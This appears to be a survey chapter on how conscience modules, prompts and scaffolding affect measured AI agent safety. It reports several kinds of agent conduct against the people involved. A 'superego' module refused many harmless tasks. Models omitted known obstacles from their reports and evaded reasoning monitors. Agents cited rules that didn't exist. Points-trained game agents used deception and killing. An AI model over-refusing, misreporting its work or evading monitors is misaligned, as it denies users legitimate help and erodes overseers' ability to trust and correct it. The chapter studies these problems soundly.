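In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) built 25 text adventure games with moral labels for every possible state in each. They gave an agent a simple "artificial conscience", a model with some commonsense moral knowledge that assessed and guided the agent's actions. They reported that it improved the agent's conduct without lowering its performance.

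MACHIAVELLI, a larger benchmark from 2023, has 134 text games. Its labels track deception, killing and other violations, the power an agent gains, and harm to other characters. The games award points for reaching goals, and harmful actions can earn points. According to the survey *AI Deception* (2023), agents trained only to score points were the best at reaching their goals and behaved the worst. GPT-4 also faced a sharp trade-off between reaching goals and behaving well.

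The benchmark's artificial conscience is a text classifier that predicts how immoral, harmful or power-seeking each action is. An agent trained by trial and error learns a value for each action, which estimates the points it will lead to. The conscience lowers that value during training if the predicted harm passes a threshold:

adjusted value = learned value − penalty

Suppose killing a guard has a value of 10 and sneaking past him has a value of 8. A penalty of 5 for killing lowers its value to 5, so the agent sneaks past.

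Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, reran this agent on the ten test games that covered the most kinds of harm. They also built a filter that leaves a trained agent unchanged and adjusts its choices only during play. For each action:

chance of choosing it = (1 − α) × agent's preference + α × classifier's preference

The last two columns of the table compare each agent with one that acts at random, which scores 100.

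| Agent | Game points | Violations | Power gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 | 164 |
| Trained with the artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
| Trained for points, filter at α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 96 |
| Trained for points, filter at α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 88 |
| Llama 2 7B | 12.8 | 104 | 101 |
| Llama 2 7B with an ethical instruction | 12.4 | 97 | 99 |

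The conscience module removed about nine-tenths of the extra violations that training for points had produced, and it reduced the agent's score by only 7 percent. That is a good result, although the agent still committed slightly more violations than one acting at random.

The agent lost far more points with the filter. Each filter targeted one kind of harm, but the table averages over all of them, so it doesn't show how well each did on its own target. At α = 0.5, the filter for deception reduced deception to 79, compared with 98 for the conscience. At α = 1, the filter for killing reduced killing to 50, compared with 102 for the conscience, but at that setting the agent earned no more points than chance. Mujtaba and colleagues show that the filter can also undo alignment from training, so whoever controls the settings decides what sort of conscience the agent has.

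These results don't show whether a conscience module works better than an ethical instruction. The model that received the instruction, Llama 2 7B, is old and barely outscored random play, so it had few points from unethical actions to give up. The agents trained for points choose using the values they have learned for each action and don't follow written instructions. The "conscience" is a classifier with a penalty attached, so there is little psychology to test.

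### A superego that checks plans

In *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego*, Watson, Amer and colleagues (2025) name their module after Freud's superego, an internal moral overseer, though they call the analogy loose. The user picks one or more "constitutions", such as vegan rules or a company's code of conduct, and sets how strictly each applies, from 1 to 5. A fixed set of rules called the universal ethical floor also always applies.

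Before the agent acts, the scaffold intercepts its plan and has a language model compare it with the rules. The module can then allow the plan, block it, suggest a change or ask the user. Like the independent review that Herd proposed, this could stop the meeting agent from cancelling another team's booking, but it adds a rulebook that the user chooses.

The benchmark tests used only the ethical floor. One set consisted of HarmBench jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The module cut the rate of harmful responses from 9.1 to 2.1 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.7 to 0.025 percent with GPT-4o, with about 4,000 prompts in each condition.

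AgentHarm is more relevant to agents because its tasks involve using tools. It includes harmless tasks as well as harmful ones.

| Agent | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.6% | About 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with superego | 99.4% | About 75%, then about 50% after changes to the rules |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.0% | About 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with superego, first version | 100% | About 52.3% |
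| Claude Sonnet 4 with superego, final version | 96.6% | 2.27% |

Watson and colleagues highlight a 98.3 percent reduction in AgentHarm's harm score for Gemini. A script that refused every request would reduce the score by 100 percent, and the lowest refusal rate they report for Gemini on harmless tasks is about 50 percent.

They reply that many of these refusals were sensible. They reviewed 19 refusals of supposedly harmless tasks with Claude and judged 11 appropriate, three debatable and five mistaken. One appropriate refusal concerned a request to download and repost YouTube videos.

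To reduce the mistakes, Watson and colleagues told the module to judge whether an action was right, not whether the agent was able to do it. They also told it to assume that users may use their own accounts, and not to treat automation as harmful in itself. The changes worked very well for Claude, and none refers to a particular test task. But they wrote the changes after seeing what the module refused on AgentHarm, then measured the improvement on the same tasks. Testing the module on new harmless tasks would show how much of the improvement generalizes.

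The final version still made some mistakes. In one case, the agent was asked to search a doctor's email for people seeking illegitimate prescriptions and confirm by email the ones that had been paid for. The module classified this as fraud prevention and approved it, possibly because it had no information that the agent could send emails. A module that checks plans needs a list of the agent's tools.

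The benchmarks also mainly test whether an agent refuses a harmful request. Cancelling another team's booking is a different problem, because the user's request is harmless and only the plan does harm. The benchmarks don't test the personal constitutions either, though these are the distinctive part of the design. In an informal trial, Watson and colleagues loaded 28 constitutions and had the agent plan a picnic. It used only a few of them and cited others that didn't exist to justify its choices.

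### Prompts from contemplative practice

In *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Laukkonen and colleagues propose building four ideas, drawn mainly from Buddhism, into AI systems. Mindfulness means continually monitoring one's own reasoning, and emptiness means treating every belief and goal as provisional. Non-duality means not seeing oneself as fundamentally separate from others, and boundless care means trying to relieve all suffering. They argue, for example, that a system that treats its goals as provisional is less likely to pursue one of them regardless of the consequences. They eventually want to build these ideas into a model's architecture or training, but their experiment tests them as prompts.

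GPT-4o answered 100 potentially harmful prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark and also graded the answers from 0 to 100. The baseline was the unmodified prompt. "Prior relaxation" is a version of emptiness in which the model reflects on its assumptions in one call and answers in another. The last column is based on the published wording of the prompts.

| Added prompt | Average score | Does it mention harm or suffering? |
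|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4 | No |
| Emptiness | 64.7 | No |
| Prior relaxation | 68.9 | Yes |
| Mindfulness | 69.4 | Yes |
| Non-duality | 71.3 | Yes |
| Boundless care | 71.6 | Yes |
| All four ideas | 74.7 | Yes |

The combined prompt raised the score by 15.3 points, or 0.96 standard deviations, a large effect. The emptiness prompt was the only one without a statistically significant gain, and it was also the only added prompt that didn't mention harm or suffering. A simple reminder to consider who might get hurt could therefore explain much of the improvement.

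The scoring makes the result harder to interpret. Harmfulness counted for only 20 percent of the score, while wisdom, empathy and constructive guidance together counted for 40 percent. The combined prompt included an instruction to be compassionate, which is part of what the grader rewarded. If the ratings for wisdom, empathy and guidance had each risen by 38 points and the harmfulness rating and all others had stayed the same, the total would have risen by the same 15 points. The experiment also included no ordinary requests, so it can't show whether the prompts made the model less helpful.

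*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) is a larger follow-up that used eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. It reports that a 171-word contemplative prompt improved safety, which was tested partly with 300 requests involving hazardous scientific knowledge. The prompt also raised the models' ratings of the world as safe and as alive on a psychological questionnaire, by about 0.6 standard deviations each. Since Laukkonen worked on both papers, this isn't an independent replication.

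The main comparisons for the contemplative prompt were no prompt and one-sentence identities such as "You are a philosopher." Neither tests whether a plain safety instruction of similar length would work as well. Models also gave more safe responses after a long conversation with a copy of themselves, so other kinds of text can have this effect too, but the conversations that drifted into spiritual language produced the most aligned responses overall.

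Warmth and safety can also conflict. *The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents* (2026) compares system prompts with different levels of supportiveness. A moderately supportive prompt did not significantly change safety, but a strongly validating one lowered the average rating for ethical safety from 1.44 to 1.06, a drop of about 0.4 standard deviations. Models given the strongly validating prompt often praised a user's harmful goals as admirable commitments. Claude and MiniMax were much less affected than Grok, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen. None of these prompts was contemplative, but the result is a good reason to grade empathy and safety separately.

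### Moral self-correction

Moral self-correction means using only instructions to make a model's answers less biased or harmful. In 2023, Ganguli and colleagues reported that large models gave less biased answers when told to avoid bias. Some versions put the instruction in the first prompt, and others have the model revise an earlier answer. As with the self-correction of reasoning errors discussed earlier, the model usually has no correct answer to check against.

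Later research has examined what the instruction changes inside the model. *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* (2024) calls the correction superficial because the output became more moral without a matching change in the hidden states, the long lists of numbers a model uses to represent the text it processes. The paper suggests that an instruction such as "please do not be biased" merely makes moral text a likely continuation. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) adds that models were not morally sensitive and made poor use of external feedback when correcting themselves.

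Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025) give a different account in *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability*, based on six models and four tasks. They found that self-correction prompts shift a model's hidden states in much the same direction as steering vectors, which researchers calculate from the difference between its hidden states for contrasting texts. Adding the prompt's shift directly to the hidden states could change the model's behaviour more than the prompt did.

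This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the superficial account, since the prompt evidently changes something inside the model. The studies may be measuring different aspects of the hidden states. Either way, they give little reason to think that the model has to reconsider a moral question to produce a better answer, because a numerical adjustment had the same kind of effect in the experiment by Lee and colleagues.

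A superficial correction can still be useful. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) accepts that moral self-correction is superficial and tries to explain why it works anyway. For an agent, a bigger concern is whether the effect lasts. If it depends on an instruction in the prompt, a scaffold that condenses a long history could remove that instruction. These experiments mostly test answers to questions, so they don't show what would happen over a long task.

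### What a fair comparison would need

Moral self-correction is close to a plain safety instruction, so it would make a good control for the more elaborate designs. *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, includes two suitable prompts. One tells the model that it is a safety-focused assistant and must follow safety policies. The other tells it to review its previous answer and correct anything that violates its ethical guidelines.

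Watson and colleagues compared their superego module only with an agent that had no superego, and Laukkonen and colleagues compared their contemplative prompts with an unmodified prompt. Neither study therefore tested whether the psychological or contemplative content itself made a difference. Comparing the following versions of the superego would separate the possible causes.

| Version of the agent | What a difference from the previous version would show |
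|---|---|
| No safeguard | |
| One-sentence safety instruction | A reminder helps |
| The full ethical rules in the agent's own prompt | Detailed rules help |
| The same rules in a second model call, called a "checker" | A separate review helps |
| The same call, called a "superego" | The psychological framing helps |

The last difference would probably be small, since the module mainly applies a list of safety rules. The separate call may well matter more, because the reviewer isn't also trying to finish the task. The obvious control for the contemplative prompts is a passage of the same length that tells the model in ordinary language to consider possible harms, admit uncertainty and be kind. Every version should also be tested on harmless tasks, because a stricter safeguard tends to increase refusals of harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

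### A safety instruction that seemed to backfire

Even a plain instruction can have unexpected effects when several agents interact. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) placed ten agents running on Llama 3.3 70B in a simulated residential facility. Over 15 turns, the situation escalated to sexual coercion and punishment of those who resisted. Some agents had an instruction of about 200 tokens to refuse to take part in harm, protect vulnerable people and keep reasoning ethically under pressure. The others had no extra text.

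Fukui scored each group on an index of "collective pathology":

index = private thoughts + sexual content − protective speech

Each term is a standardised measure of how often certain markers or keywords appeared. Passages in parentheses or between asterisks counted as private thoughts, which Fukui interprets as a sign of withdrawal from the group.

In the first experiment, which had 150 runs, giving the instruction to all ten agents instead of none lowered the index by 1.84 standard deviations in English but raised it by 0.77 in Japanese. Fukui, who calls this reversal "alignment backfire", later tested two more models.

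| Model | Effect in English | Effect in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.84 | +0.77 |
| GPT-4o mini | −1.21 | −0.50 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | −0.62 | −0.14 |

Only the two Llama results and GPT-4o mini's English result were statistically significant. The reversal did not recur in either new model, although with ten runs per condition a moderate effect would have been easy to miss. The instruction also did not reliably increase protective speech in those models, so its effect on them is unclear.

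Fukui also ran Llama 1,174 times across 16 languages. The index fell in eight languages and rose in the other eight, which included Dutch, Italian and French, but the rise across the second group wasn't significant. It is safer to conclude that the instruction brought no clear benefit in about half the languages.

A higher index doesn't necessarily mean the agents behaved worse. In the 16-language experiment, the two groups of languages differed significantly only in private thoughts, not in sexual content or protective speech. An agent that writes down its private thoughts may be withdrawing, as Fukui suggests, or working out how to object. In the first experiment, the instruction increased protective speech in Japanese by 63 percent, as it was partly meant to.

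Fukui replies that the kind of protective speech matters. In Japanese, about 89 percent of it was general appeals to harmony, such as calls for everyone to support one another, compared with 41 percent in English. Agents can make such appeals without confronting the person doing harm. However, the Japanese share was almost the same without the instruction, so the instruction produced more protective speech but didn't change what kind it was.

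A language mismatch could explain the result more simply. The instruction was in English in every condition, so Japanese-speaking agents had to follow instructions in a different language from their conversation. Fukui acknowledges this and notes that no condition tested a Japanese version of the instruction by itself. The study also had no control with 200 tokens of neutral text. The first experiment was exploratory, although the paper's abstract describes all four as preregistered.

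In another experiment, Fukui tried to fix the problem by telling agents to address people by name and respond to their particular needs. The agents used names more often but often just added them to the same general appeals. In Japanese, the index was higher with this extra instruction than with the safety instruction alone, though the difference could be due to chance. The agents could only talk, so the simulations can't show whether either instruction would change what an agent does when it has tools.

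## How does scaffolding change measured safety?

Common scaffolds have small average effects on safety benchmarks, but large gains and losses for particular models and tests. In the most detailed experiment so far, one scaffold clearly lowered the average safety score, and much of the drop came from hiding the answer options from part of the agent. Stored experience and added instructions can also change how safely an agent behaves, even when the underlying model stays the same.

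### An experiment with four set-ups

Developers build conscience modules to make agents safer, but they build most scaffolds for other purposes and often test a model's safety without a scaffold. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* (2026), a post by David Gringras, describes his test of whether scaffolding changes measured safety. Gringras has since removed faulty records and revised the analysis, which changes some of the post's conclusions.

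Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered the same questions in four set-ups:

- Direct use, with one call to the model.
- ReAct, with up to five rounds of reasoning and simple tools.
- A critic, in which a second call looks for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content and the first agent may then revise its answer once.
- Map-reduce, in which the model splits a question into sub-questions, separate "worker" calls answer them, and a final call combines the answers.

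| Benchmark | Questions | What counts as a safe answer |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 800 | The answer the passage supports, or "unknown" if it supports none |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | The true option, not a common misconception |
| Sycophancy | 500 | The option that doesn't simply agree with the user |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | 500 | Help with a harmless request, or refusal of a harmful one |

The experiment produced 62,808 answers, of which 60,112 remained after exclusions. Most of the excluded answers were 2,000 sycophancy answers that came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro. Gringras preregistered the hypotheses and a margin of 2 percentage points for treating two set-ups as equivalent. Code scored about 81 percent of the answers against a key. A language model judged the rest after a cleaning step removed signs of which scaffold had produced them.

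These scaffolds are mostly not psychological. None has a store of beliefs, a long-term memory or a personality, and only the critic resembles reflection or a conscience. ReAct used a tool in only about a quarter of its recorded runs, and the rest were effectively a single model call with different instructions. The benchmarks also consist of questions and give the agent nothing to act on, so they can't show whether it would cancel another team's booking.

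### Small averages, large differences

Across all questions, 75.9 percent of answers were safe with direct use, 75.1 percent with ReAct, 75.0 percent with the critic and 68.6 percent with map-reduce. ReAct and the critic stayed within the 2-point margin. Map-reduce lowered the safe share by 7.3 points (95 percent interval 6.4 to 8.1). The next table gives the change from direct use, in percentage points, for each benchmark.

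| Benchmark | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |

The critic's average is near zero because a substantial loss on BBQ offsets gains on two other benchmarks. A developer who cared mainly about what one of these benchmarks measures would learn little from the average.

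Map-reduce also affected models differently, lowering the overall score by about 15 points for Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 but raising it by about 1 point for Llama 4 and Gemini 3 Pro. The choice of scaffold explained only 0.5 percent of the variation in answers, compared with 15.1 percent for the choice of benchmark. Yet DeepSeek's TruthfulQA score varied by 47.5 points between its best and worst set-ups. Effects in opposite directions cancel in an average, so a small overall share doesn't mean developers can ignore the scaffold.

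Map-reduce's gain on XSTest and OR-Bench could come from models refusing less often overall, because three-quarters of the requests are harmless. A model that never refused would score 75 percent, slightly above the 74.5 percent that the tested models averaged with direct use. With map-reduce, GPT-5.2 wrongly refused 37.1 percent of harmless requests, down from 57.1 percent. But Llama 4 refused only 83.2 percent of harmful requests, down from 94.4 percent.

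### One question shown both ways

An invented question in the style of BBQ shows how map-reduce can produce an unsafe score. The passage reads: "A 25-year-old and a 78-year-old were waiting at a bank's help desk." The question is who couldn't use the bank's app, and the options are the 25-year-old, the 78-year-old and "not enough information".

| Step | Direct use | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|
| First call | Sees the passage, question and options | Sees the same text and splits the question |
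| Worker call | None | Sees only "Which age group has more trouble with banking apps?" |
| Worker's answer | None | "Older people" |
| Final answer | "Not enough information" | "The 78-year-old" |
| Score | Safe | Unsafe |

The worker's answer is reasonable for the question it received. It received neither the passage nor an option that would prompt it to consider whether the passage settled the matter. The final call receives the original question and options, but it also receives the worker's answer and may rely on it.

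Gringras recorded the input to each call in 150 map-reduce runs. Answer-option markers appeared in 75 of the original questions but in only 8 of the 423 worker prompts. In a repair experiment, every worker then received the options and an instruction to consider them. Each model answered 200 questions, half from BBQ and half from TruthfulQA.

| Model | Safe with direct use | Safe with map-reduce | Safe with options restored |
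|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Across the five models, restoring the options recovered 103 of the 173 safe answers that map-reduce had lost, or about 60 percent. It recovered nearly all of them for Opus and none for Llama. In the original post, Gringras concluded that the scaffold effect was really a format effect. The revised analysis is more cautious because restoring the options also changed the workers' instructions. The remaining losses could also have several causes.

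Another comparison also suggests that missing information causes the losses. On 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek, Gringras's map-reduce scaffold lost 28 points, while a LangChain version whose workers also saw the original question lost 4. However, the sample was small, and the two versions differed in other ways.

The loss is real for anyone whose scaffold drops part of the user's request, and in deployment the missing part could be a safety instruction instead of a list of options. But the result is weak evidence that splitting up a task makes a model's values worse.

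### Multiple choice and open answers

The format of a safety test can affect the results even without a scaffold. Gringras gave five models 220 questions, once with answer options and once without. The table includes two comparison tests, one on facts about AI systems and one on general knowledge (MMLU).

| Test | Safe or correct with options | Safe or correct without options |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
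| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% |

Listing answer options may make sycophancy more likely because one of the options agrees with the user. But the two formats were also scored differently, with code checking the chosen letters and a language model judging the open answers, so a lenient judge could account for part of the safety gains. MMLU scores moved in the opposite direction, which is evidence against the judge being lenient on every test. However, each test had its own scoring instructions, so the judge could still have been lenient on the safety tests. Having people score the answers without knowing which model wrote them would be a stronger check.

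Gringras's post reported that 83.0 percent of multiple-choice answers on BBQ were safe. The revised figure is 94.3 percent, which reduces the effect from a gap of 16 points to about 5.

Scoring errors can also produce misleading results. While testing commercial agent frameworks, Gringras found a 48-point gap between two of them on the questions about AI. The scoring program had counted the pronoun "I" in long answers as an option letter, and fixing this reduced the gap to 15 points. Scoring refusals by keyword instead of with a language model would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

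### Why bias and sycophancy scores moved apart

The critic improved sycophancy scores but lowered scores on BBQ, a bias benchmark. Both effects may have occurred because it made models reconsider their answers. In half of BBQ's questions, the passage doesn't contain the answer, and the critic raised the share of correct "unknown" answers from 96.8 to 98.6 percent. In the other half, the passage contains the answer, and accuracy fell from 84.9 to 67.9 percent.

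If the passage about the bank adds that the 78-year-old had forgotten his password and couldn't open the app, naming him becomes the correct answer. A model that has just read a warning about age bias may still answer "not enough information", which is scored as wrong on BBQ. The lower score mostly reflects excessive caution rather than more prejudice.

Models had more room to improve on sycophancy, since they resisted the user's view only 33.8 percent of the time when used directly. The critic's instructions also included looking for sycophancy. Gringras didn't test which of these explains the gain.

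A follow-up experiment held the number of calls at four and varied the wording of the review across three versions, from mild to aggressive. On 300 BBQ questions, the mild version changed each model's accuracy by less than 4 points compared with direct use. An aggressive search for bias lowered accuracy for all six models, by 2.3 points (Opus) to 22 points (Mistral). On questions the passage answered, "unknown" responses rose from 9.4 to 31.6 percent.

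An aggressive search for misconceptions had the opposite effect on TruthfulQA, improving all six models' scores by 0.4 to 18.7 points. Llama 4 gained the most, but more than half of its gain also appeared with the mild version, so the aggressive wording doesn't explain all of it. The mild version is close to the matched control that most studies of conscience modules lack. The results suggest that instructions to reconsider help where a model is often wrong and do harm where it is usually right.

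Map-reduce lowered BBQ scores by making models too ready to guess. With map-reduce, DeepSeek chose a stereotyped answer to 28.9 percent of the unanswerable questions, compared with 2.7 percent in direct use. Another scaffold lowered scores by a similar amount but had nearly the opposite fault, making models too cautious.

Map-reduce also made some models more sycophantic and others less so. The sycophancy questions describe the user, including details such as his political views. When Opus carried the user's politics, values or opinions into its sub-questions, it resisted the user's view 18.7 percent of the time, compared with 46.0 percent when it left them out. Opus carried them over in about half the questions, and Llama 4 in about a quarter. This might explain why Opus got worse and Llama 4 improved. But Gringras looked for the pattern after seeing the results, and the questions where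 a model mentions politics may be harder.

### Which model is safest?

The sycophancy results show how easily a ranking can change. The first two numeric columns cover all 500 questions with answer options, and the last two cover the 70 sycophancy questions from the format experiment.

| Model | Direct use | Map-reduce | 70 questions, with options | 70 questions, without options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
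| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | 42.1% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | 57.1% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | 32.1% | 48.6% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | 22.1% | 53.6% |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | 15.0% | 29.3% |

Opus ranks first with direct use and third with map-reduce. On the 70 questions, GPT-5.2 leads with answer options and Opus leads without them. But Opus also leads on the full set with options, so this second reversal seems to depend on the choice of questions as well as the format. The sycophancy questions came from an earlier Claude model, which might favour or disadvantage Opus.

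Gringras estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well differences between models' average safety scores would hold up with other scaffolds and benchmarks. The estimate was 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88. The earlier post had given an estimate of zero and ruled out any reliable overall score. The revised interval is too wide to tell whether a single score is almost useless or quite dependable.

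Gringras built the testing software with Opus 4.6, which may have biased the results. With Opus excluded, map-reduce still lowered the average by 5.6 points, but the small losses with ReAct and the critic were no longer statistically significant.

### Searching for safer and less safe scaffolds

Gringras tested standard designs, while *AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) used an automated search that generates scaffolds, tests them and builds new ones from the best. The search found scaffolds with higher safety scores when it optimised for both safety and ability, and scaffolds with lower safety scores when it optimised for unsafe behaviour.

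The two studies are compatible because a search looks for unusual designs, and standard designs can still have little effect on average. *AgentBreeder* shows that the program around a model can raise or lower its safety score. But a search that rewards high scores on a safety benchmark may find scaffolds that only do well on that benchmark. Like the superego module, the winning scaffold therefore needs to be checked on new and harmless tasks.

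### When experience makes an agent less safe

A scaffold with memory can change an agent's behaviour after its developers have finished testing it. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) studied agents that learn from their own experience and found that accumulating memories could weaken their safety alignment.

The meeting agent could go wrong this way without any malicious input. Suppose it once freed a room by moving another team's booking, and the user thanked it. The scaffold stores this as a success and retrieves it the next time no room is free. After several such cases, the agent's records contain examples of moving other people's bookings but none of the complaints, which went to someone else. The model hasn't changed, but the prompt now presents the harmful choice as the usual one.

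The earlier experiments on inherited goal drift and edited personalities fit this account, but neither shows that memory in general makes agents less safe. A useful test would run the same model with no records, with harmless records, and with equally long records of success through careless methods, then compare its harmful actions and its refusals of harmless requests. Developers would also need to repeat their safety tests as the memory grows, since a test with an empty memory is weak evidence of how the agent will behave a year later.

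### Instructions that make an agent report obstacles

An agent may finish only part of a task and not report what stopped it. For example, the meeting agent might be unable to open Chloe's calendar, book Tuesday at 3 anyway, and report only that the meeting is booked. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this in a section on "blocker deception". According to OpenAI's own summary, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles, although they performed similarly on most other alignment tests.

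OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that instructions added in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. This improves the alignment of the whole system, since people who use the models through Codex get more complete reports regardless of why the instructions work. The result also suggests that the models often have the relevant information and can report it when told to, so at least some omissions don't come from failing to notice the obstacle.

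The gain is much weaker evidence about the model itself. The model may have left out obstacles because it classed them as unimportant, or because training rewarded reports that sounded successful. An instruction could reduce the omissions in either case. If that reward is the cause, the model might still leave out a failure that the instruction doesn't mention, or omit obstacles again when another company uses it in an agent without the instruction.

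Test results are also harder to interpret if the model recognises the test. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing it was being tested, and that it was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that alignment may therefore have declined even where scores are similar. This applies to the models' results in general and isn't evidence that the Codex instructions fail in ordinary use.

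Running the same tasks with and without the instructions, in both Codex and another agent, would show how much the improvement depends on the scaffold. Tests with obstacles that the instructions don't describe would show whether the model reports honestly in general or only follows a narrow rule. In everyday use, code could compare the agent's final report with its log of failed commands and flag any failure the report leaves out.
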